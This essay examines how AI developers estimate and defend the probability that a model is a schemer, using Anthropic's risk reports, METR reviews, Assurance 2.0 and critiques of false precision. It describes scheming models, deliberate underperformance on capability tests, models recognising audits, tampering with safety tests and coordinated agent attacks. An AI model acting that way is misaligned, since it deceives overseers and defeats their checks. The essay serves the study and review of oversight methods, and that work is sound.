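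Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses a simpler split. It separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Anthropic describes the sources of evidence for the two estimates as "often independent", but it used its tests of covert capabilities for both. If those tests were misleading, both estimates would be too low.

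A model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this problem, but he thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the limitations of its assessment.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, propose a safety case that depends almost entirely on a similar claim. They wrote five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its knowledge of its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level. A developer can make this argument without knowing anything about the model's goals, but has no other argument to rely on once a model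 starts passing the tests.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

The same allowance for error can apply to a whole argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a low probability has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The underlying theory could be wrong, the expert could have left something out when applying it, or there could be a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the bad outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then:

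P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument is flawed, it gives no reason to believe its figure, so P(X | not A), the fallback, is the probability the developer would assign to the bad outcome without the argument. The fallback need not be 1, because a flaw in the argument does not make the bad outcome certain.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's argument puts the chance of scheming at 0.5 percent, and its fallback is 10 percent. If f is the chance of a flaw, the claim of "below one percent" requires:

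0.005 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f < 0.01

This is true only if f is below about 5 percent, so the developer has to be more than about 95 percent sure of an argument that combines a prior, several audits and an estimate of how many schemers those audits miss.

A target of 1 in 10,000 is far more demanding. Even if the argument ruled out scheming completely, a 10 percent fallback multiplied by f would have to be below 0.0001, so f would have to be below 0.1 percent. More test runs or model organisms would then help only if they made a flaw in the argument less likely, because the argument's own figure is already zero. The table gives the limits for other fallbacks.

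| Fallback probability of scheming | Highest chance of a flaw for a 1 percent target, if the argument gives 0.5 percent | Highest chance of a flaw for a 1 in 10,000 target, if the argument gives zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 percent | 14 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 2 percent | 33 percent | 0.5 percent |

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Physicists had argued that its collisions could not create anything that would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments are flawed. AI developers have published too few safety cases for a similar count, so the hypothetical developer has to judge the chance of a flaw for itself.

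The fallback also depends on what is wrong with the argument. Suppose the argument, if sound, puts the chance of scheming at 0.5 percent. There is a 3 percent chance that it contains an arithmetic error, in which case the developer would put the chance of scheming at 1 percent. There is also a 1 percent chance that the model can hide from every test, in which case the developer would put the chance of scheming at 30 percent. The overall probability is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.81 percent. The second flaw is a third as likely as the first but adds ten times as much to the total, so the developer should spend more effort testing whether the model can hide than checking the arithmetic.

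A second argument can help a lot if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have an independent 3 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.09 percent, which just meets the requirement for the 1 in 10,000 target. But if both assume that the model lacks covert capabilities, and this assumption has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 percent. With a 10 percent fallback, that alone contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the target.

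### From "very low" to "low"

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low", as it had in 2025. In April, it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more autonomously. It raised the rating to low in its August report.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. But according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. This looks contradictory, since a company would normally report the risk its arguments support.

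Anthropic's decision makes sense if the incidents made it less sure of the arguments themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1 percent if the arguments are sound and 5 percent if they are flawed. With a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.15 percent. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10 percent, the overall risk rises to 0.59 percent, even though the estimate based on sound arguments is still 0.1 percent. Anthropic didn't present its decision as such a calculation, and nothing it published shows how large an increase in uncertainty it had in mind.

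Mowshowitz agrees with the change and leans towards "medium". He would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim about the covered risks, because so much could be wrong with how Anthropic models the problem. Reading the arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better ones. That is reasonable if the company had every incentive to present its strongest case.

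He also notes that the August report retroactively revised one of Anthropic's February ratings from very low to low. The February report contained only four ratings. One revision is too little evidence to estimate how often such ratings are wrong, but it would be surprising if the chance of a flaw in each were as low as the 0.1 percent in the earlier example.

### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

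So far the chance of a flaw has been a single guess. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, includes a way to calculate it from smaller doubts.

The developer starts with its main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims, until each one rests directly on evidence. At every step, the smaller claims should be enough to prove the larger one. If they are, the larger claim can be false only when at least one of the smaller claims is false, which gives a simple limit:

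P(larger claim is false) ≤ sum of P(smaller claim is false)

This holds even if the doubts are related, so the developer doesn't have to show that they are independent. But small doubts soon add up. If the hypothetical developer's case depends on 20 claims and it has a 1 percent doubt about each, the chance of a flaw could be as high as 20 percent. With a 10 percent fallback, the chance of scheming it calculates would rise from 0.5 percent to 2.4 percent. To keep the total doubt below 5 percent, its average doubt per claim would have to be below 0.25 percent.

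Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow. If a developer claims that its audit would have caught a schemer, one defeater is that the model might have recognised that it was being audited. The developer has to investigate each defeater and then refute it, change the argument or record the remaining doubt. This process is useful even to someone who distrusts the method's arithmetic.

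Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. To get a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. They used language models in place of all the experts.

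Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt improved the safety case. They also suggest a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Using a panel of language models makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it does not make them accurate. The models may have been trained on much the same text, so they could all make the same mistake, which is a particular worry if they are used to judge whether a similar model can be trusted.

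Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) of NASA had already criticised such calculations in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. The inventors of these techniques usually tried them on one example and showed the answer looked plausible. They rarely ran experiments or compared their results with the history of real systems. Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques could give implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that nobody should use them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service until the techniques had been validated further.

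A technique that averages the confidence in each claim can give a high result for an argument that has failed. For example, if an argument needs all ten of its claims and evidence has refuted one, the argument fails, but the average is still 89 percent when the other nine each have 99 percent confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the error comes from calculating without regard to the argument's logic. Their method first checks whether the smaller claims prove the larger one, and the refuted claim then contributes a doubt of 100 percent. This resolves the example but does not meet the demand for validation. To validate a calculated 5 percent chance of a flaw, someone would have to collect many safety cases with that figure and find that about one in 20 was flawed. Barrett and colleagues defend the calculation more modestly, saying it helps developers find the weakest parts of their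 argument. For that purpose, it only needs to rank the doubts roughly correctly.

### What outside reviewers found

The people who build a safety case are badly placed to judge how likely it is to contain a mistake, so Anthropic has given METR access to several of its risk reports, including unpublished material.

METR (2026) published its most critical review in May. Anthropic had argued, in the February report's section on automated research and development, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, and had significant objections to the rigour of the overall argument and to how Anthropic had interpreted its evidence.

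By then, Claude was scoring too highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for them to be informative. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and inferred from this that the overall risk was very low.

Sixteen staff members are a small sample for such an important claim. Even if they were a random sample of a large staff and had all given the same answer, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than 17 percent of their colleagues disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that figure but not the chance that the staff had all misjudged the model in the same way.

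METR's finding concerns the argument, and the risk could still be very low. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the finding raises P(not A), which moves the estimate towards the fallback. A reader who already thought the risk was tiny for other reasons would hardly change their estimate, but one who relied only on Anthropic's argument would have to change it a great deal.

A review of a safety case depends heavily on what the reviewers can see, and the case can change after they approve it, just as a model can change after an audit. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the second version, and promised an updated review if the public text differed in any way that affected its opinion.

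When METR reviewed the same report, it could draw on its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete and its earlier impressions of how often recent Claude models cheat (METR 2026). A reviewer who has only the company's account can mostly just check whether the conclusion follows from it, but one with independent data can also discover that a premise is false.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms still could not have checked, for example, whether the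 transcripts behind a claim were complete. In July, Anthropic missed one of its own incidents because of incomplete transcripts.

METR had much better access for its next review, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks these models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of automation. Anthropic had concluded that its models were still below that threshold.

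## The charge of false precision, and alternatives to a single number

Some critics think nobody should put a probability on the dangers of AI. They call such figures false precision, meaning that the number is more exact than the evidence supports. Most of them are criticizing forecasts of human extinction, but the same objection applies to a developer's claim of a "below one percent chance of scheming".

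### Three ways to defend a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for forecasts of extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Using a different set of past data might change the insurer's estimate by 20 percent, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for insurance. AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the reference classes proposed instead, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether humans would lose control of a highly capable AI.

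A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency depends on size, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of impacts large enough to threaten humanity. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction.

Without either of these, a forecaster can point to a good record, but a good record at predicting elections would not persuade anyone that aliens will land within a year. Records are even less useful for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below one percent. If the two forecast different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. If they forecast the same events, it would take about 100,000, which is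 still 27 years at ten forecasts a day.

Existing forecasts disagree as much as one would expect from this argument. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median estimate among forecasters with strong general forecasting records was 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

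The wording of the question can matter even more. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2 percent when asked for a percentage. When researchers instead gave them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

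### From extinction to one model

The hypothetical developer's claim is much narrower than a forecast of extinction, and some of the evidence for it has a reference class. The developer can count test runs, plant bad actions to see whether its monitors catch them, and test its audit on model organisms. It has no such data for its prior, because there are too few comparable models and nobody can verify that any of them was not a schemer.

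The developer's data may also not cover the case that matters. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks that found a clear statistical pattern in the number of deaths. Extending that pattern to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. The essay advises against taking this figure seriously, because a trend that holds from one death to a few thousand may not hold for billions. A developer that applies its miss rate for planted schemers to natural ones is also extrapolating, with no intermediate cases to show whether the rate stays the same.

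Theory helps even less. Bayes' rule determines how to combine a prior with an audit result, but no tested theory predicts how often training produces a schemer.

A developer could best improve its forecasting record by predicting, before each release, how many serious incidents its monitors will confirm in the first three months, or how often the model will take harmful actions in a new test. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones because the results arrive soon enough to show who forecasts well. If a developer's 90 percent ranges contained the right answer only half the time, a regulator would have good reason to distrust its one percent upper bound on the probability of misalignment. Even a good record of predicting common failures would be weak evidence that the developer can predict rare ones.

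Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and say that forecasts may help companies. They want anyone who would restrict people's freedom because of a high estimate to justify that estimate. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical developer has to justify its low estimate, because it is using that estimate to expose other people to a risk. A reviewer should mainly look for reasons why the estimate might be too low. Such an error could take a long time to discover from experience. If 20 models each have an independent one percent chance of being a schemer, as in the earlier example, there is an 82 percent chance that none is, so events would probably not contradict a developer that had claimed 0.01 percent.

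### Numbers that lend authority

The dispute became more public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the percentage sounds scientific and gives the claim unearned authority. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people would mistake the figure for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that forecasters' numbers are misleading, even if unintentionally.

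This objection is stronger against a company's figure for its own product. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), points out that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. A regulator might question a developer that wrote "we think this model is probably fine" but accept "0.8 percent", even if both came from the same staff discussion.

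Defenders of forecasting reply that giving a number also makes an author easier to criticise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer puts the chance that a model is a schemer at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Both agree that, within a year, monitors would catch a schemer tampering with a safety test in 20 percent of cases and would wrongly flag an aligned model for it in 0.1 percent. The first reviewer should then put the chance of a flag within the year at 2.1 percent, and the second at 0.12 percent. If the model were flagged, the first would raise their estimate that it is a schemer to 96 percent and the second to 17 percent. If both had written only "unlikely", they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

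This reply works only if the developer publishes how it arrived at the figure. If it publishes only "0.8 percent", critics can dispute nothing except the developer's good judgement.

### Randomness and ignorance

Other critics argue that probability is the wrong tool for a danger nobody understands. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness (which face of a die will come up) from ignorance (not knowing what is on the faces). He thinks ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk, and that a single probability hides it.

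In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He argues that a forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline, and that nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford sees more promise in a new project that also forecasts smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe those.

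An essay in Breakthrough Journal also rejects extinction as the standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. It recommends that analysts examine the specific routes to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. The essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website. A developer can answer this objection by specifying whose intentions count and which behaviour it calls misaligned.

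A measurable event may still be the wrong one to forecast. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that the demand might come from laptops and game consoles. A developer could likewise predict correctly how often a single agent misbehaves but be unprepared for hundreds of agents organising an attack together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

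### Deciding without a trusted number

A developer that releases a model without stating a probability of scheming still acts as if that probability were low enough to justify the release. Suppose the developer expects the release to be worth $2 billion and thinks that a schemer would do $100 billion of damage on average (both figures are invented). If it weighs a dollar of damage the same as a dollar of benefit, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of scheming is below 2 percent. This threshold is not evidence about the model, but it is the bound the developer would have to defend. A developer that expected other people to bear the damage might release the model at a much higher probability.

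Doubt about a figure is also no evidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented below their essay that someone who distrusts all the estimates can't confidently call the restrictions unnecessary. The mathematician Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed to advise a new safety institute because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are high.

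Ignorance doesn't justify a high figure either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the example of a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and so, out of humility, gives Yellowstone a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Geologists can correct his estimate, but nobody can yet do the same for an estimate of scheming, so a regulator has to decide in advance whether the developer or its critics must supply the missing evidence.

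### What readers understand by "very low"

Verbal labels are the most common alternative, and Anthropic uses them throughout its risk reports. Part of the reason, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), is that in other fields the term "safety case" often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. His team therefore called its 60-page document a risk report and concluded that the risk was "very low".

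Phrases such as "very unlikely" avoid false precision, but readers attach their own numbers to them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports containing such phrases, and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The answers overlapped with the official ranges by 32 percent on average among people who saw only the words, and by 66 percent among those who saw the official range in brackets beside the phrase. Offering the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up made little difference.

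Words for low probabilities cause even larger misunderstandings in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words. The pooled estimate for "rare" was 10 percent, whereas European drug labels use the word for probabilities of at most 0.1 percent.

| Phrase | Who uses it | Meaning |
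|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | American intelligence agencies | 5 to 20 percent |
| Very unlikely | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | below 10 percent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | below 1 percent |
| Rare | European drug labels | 0.01 to 0.1 percent |
| Rare | Members of the public | 7 to 21 percent, depending on the study |

Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". The illustrative calculation for its risk report, which uses invented numbers, gives this a probability of 2 percent and puts the total risk at 0.11 percent. If the probability were 20 percent, which American intelligence agencies would also call very unlikely, the total risk would be 0.83 percent. A regulator with a numerical target could not tell from the phrase "very unlikely" whether a model met it.

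The simplest remedy is to print a range beside every label. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which ranges, with or without words, worked better than words alone. Numbers do not remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 percent chance of doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that term for a figure about a thousand times lower.

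### Ranges, missing evidence and several priors

A range such as "0.2 to 5 percent" expresses more uncertainty than a single figure, but it can still leave unclear how confident the developer is that the true value lies inside it. The Reactor Safety Study showed that experts can make such ranges much too narrow. A developer might also report the range but compare only its middle with the target.

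Lohn proposes dividing the uncertainty into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). In his example, someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, so C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. At least one face has a star, and as many as four could. A probability based only on the known faces is C ÷ (C + N), or 1/3.

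The developer's one percent could therefore describe two different situations. If C is 0.01 and N is 0.99, the developer thinks it has all the evidence it needs. If C is 0.001, N is 0.099 and I is 0.9, the probability is still one percent, but nine tenths of the evidence is missing and scheming is 90 percent plausible in Lohn's sense. A regulator could tell these situations apart by also asking how strong the evidence is that the model is a schemer, and how strong the evidence is that it isn't.

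The method gives less clear results when experts disagree. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe, another is 20 percent certain, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule combines these judgments into a 4.2 percent probability of catastrophe, with no ignorance. Another gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn accepts that such differences are a serious shortcoming and that experts are still trying to quantify the unknowable. The method also doesn't determine whether to release a model when the belief is low and the plausibility is high.

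A list of results for several priors is easier to understand. Readers can find the prior closest to their own view and see whether the claim still holds. But the list doesn't show which priors have good arguments behind them, and a developer can make its result look typical by leaving out the highest priors.

### Arguments that avoid a probability of scheming

Anthropic originally hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that its model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it didn't want to commit sabotage, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Bowman reports that none was strong enough alone. He calls the first "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, because current models can do a lot of harm if nobody monitors them. He is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but can't exclude rare cases in which something makes a model depart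 from its normal character. No leading company had all the infrastructure needed for the third argument. Anthropic therefore defended a few dozen smaller claims and applied them to nine routes to catastrophe.

A claim that a model is incapable of harm also leaves a probability unstated, the chance that the tests underestimated its abilities. The developer has to explain why failing those particular tests means the model could not do harm in use. Feakins and colleagues found that one published framework omitted this explanation. It gave evidence, but no argument, for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

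Another approach is the British duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues see an advantage in using it for catastrophic risks, whose severity can seem infinite. Multiplying infinite severity by any nonzero probability gives an infinite expected harm, which would forbid every release, whereas a developer could meet this duty without reducing the risk to zero. However, a developer could also meet it without knowing how much risk remains. A model with a 10 percent chance of scheming could pass if nobody knew of a practicable way to make it safer, so the duty needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk, as in British nuclear guidance.

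A developer could instead name in advance the observations that would make it stop using the model, such as a confirmed attempt by the model to alter its own transcripts. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent could both agree to this rule. But if only 30 percent of scheming models would do such a thing within a year (an invented number), the other 70 percent would remain in use. The rule also prevents serious harm only if the first visible sign comes before it.

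### What established safety practice asks for

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make a different criticism. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. That record gives no reason to trust a developer's safety case if the developer uses the name without following the practices.

The main difference they identify is when the work begins. An established safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing too dangerous. Engineers do test jet engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design.

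The engineers first list the hazards and try to eliminate them. If they can't eliminate one, they make it less likely or less harmful. They log each hazard and the risk that remains. A named risk owner must then accept that risk or pay for further safeguards.

This would change the evidence a reviewer has. For example, Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left certain practice tasks out of Mythos 5's training. With a hazard log, a reviewer could have seen who made that decision, what effect they expected and which later test was supposed to check for it. Such records might also help a developer justify its prior, which otherwise depends on general arguments about training.

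Without this process, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision the company has already made. A precise figure would make such a document more persuasive without making the model safer.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. They consider two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, and describe controls for each during development, deployment and later use. They give no overall probability, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on AI. But a risk owner can't sensibly accept a remaining risk without some idea of its size.

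The size can easily mislead, as it does in their own example. They describe OpenAI and Apollo's training as reducing the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Those figures are rates of covert actions in tests, and the probability that the trained model is a schemer could be higher or lower.

### The claim in a form that a reviewer can check

The hypothetical developer could rewrite "below one percent chance of scheming" as follows. All the numbers are invented.

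| Part of the claim | What the developer states | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The released model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The figure excludes scheming that begins only after release. | Does the definition include a model that behaves well until it believes nobody is testing it? |
| Conditions | Twelve months of use by the company's own engineers, with the same weights and monitoring throughout | Are these the weights that the auditors examined? |
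| Prior | 4 percent, based on the model's abilities and training | Has the developer used the same evidence again later in the argument? |
| Audit miss rate | 15 percent. The audit caught 40 out of 40 model organisms, so the limit is 7.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. The developer doubled this because natural schemers may be harder to catch. | Does the audit also catch new model organisms that the reviewer supplies? |
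| Result if the argument is sound | 0.62 percent after a clean audit | Does the arithmetic follow, and did the developer report every audit? |
| Allowance for a flawed argument | A 10 percent chance of a flaw, in which case the probability returns to 4 percent | Which possible flaws did the developer investigate, and which remain open? |
| Overall figure | 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.96 percent | How far can each input change before the figure exceeds one percent? |
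| Withdrawal | The audit misses a new model organism, a reviewer confirms covert sabotage, or the weights, users or monitoring change. | Can the named risk owner stop the model's use the same day? |

The claim only just holds, and the next table shows how much it depends on the prior. The miss rate and the chance of a flaw stay the same throughout the table, and the probability is assumed to return to the prior if the argument is flawed.

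| Prior | Overall probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 4 percent | 0.96 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.47 percent |

A prior of 4.2 percent would raise the result to one percent, and nobody can distinguish 4.2 from 4 percent on present evidence. If the audit missed one new model organism after catching the first 40, the result would rise to about 1.2 percent. The developer should therefore write "about one percent, if the prior is 4 percent", unless it finds better evidence.

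Catching 100 model organisms out of 100 would lower the figure to 0.62 percent, and the claim would then hold for priors up to about 6.4 percent. Nearly two thirds of that 0.62 percent would come from the chance of a flaw, and testing more model organisms of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. The 10 percent is a judgement, and the reviewer has to assess it by looking for flaws.

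### Signs of a bad claim

A reviewer should be suspicious if a claim has any of these features:

- The figure has more decimal places than its inputs justify. "0.73 percent" means little if the prior could be 2 or 10 percent.

- The developer has multiplied several probabilities without considering how they are related. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming an even chance of surviving each stage of the contest. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* suggests that he overlooked how success at one stage made success at the next more likely.

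- The experts answered only one version of the question. If their answers change greatly when the developer asks for odds instead of a percentage, they don't have a stable estimate to report.

- A rate of bad runs appears as the probability that the model is a schemer, or the total includes runs in which the model had no opportunity to misbehave.

- The first calculation missed the target and a later one just met it. The reviewer should ask for every draft, including those for snapshots of the model that the developer abandoned.

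- The developer can't name any observation that would make it raise the figure.
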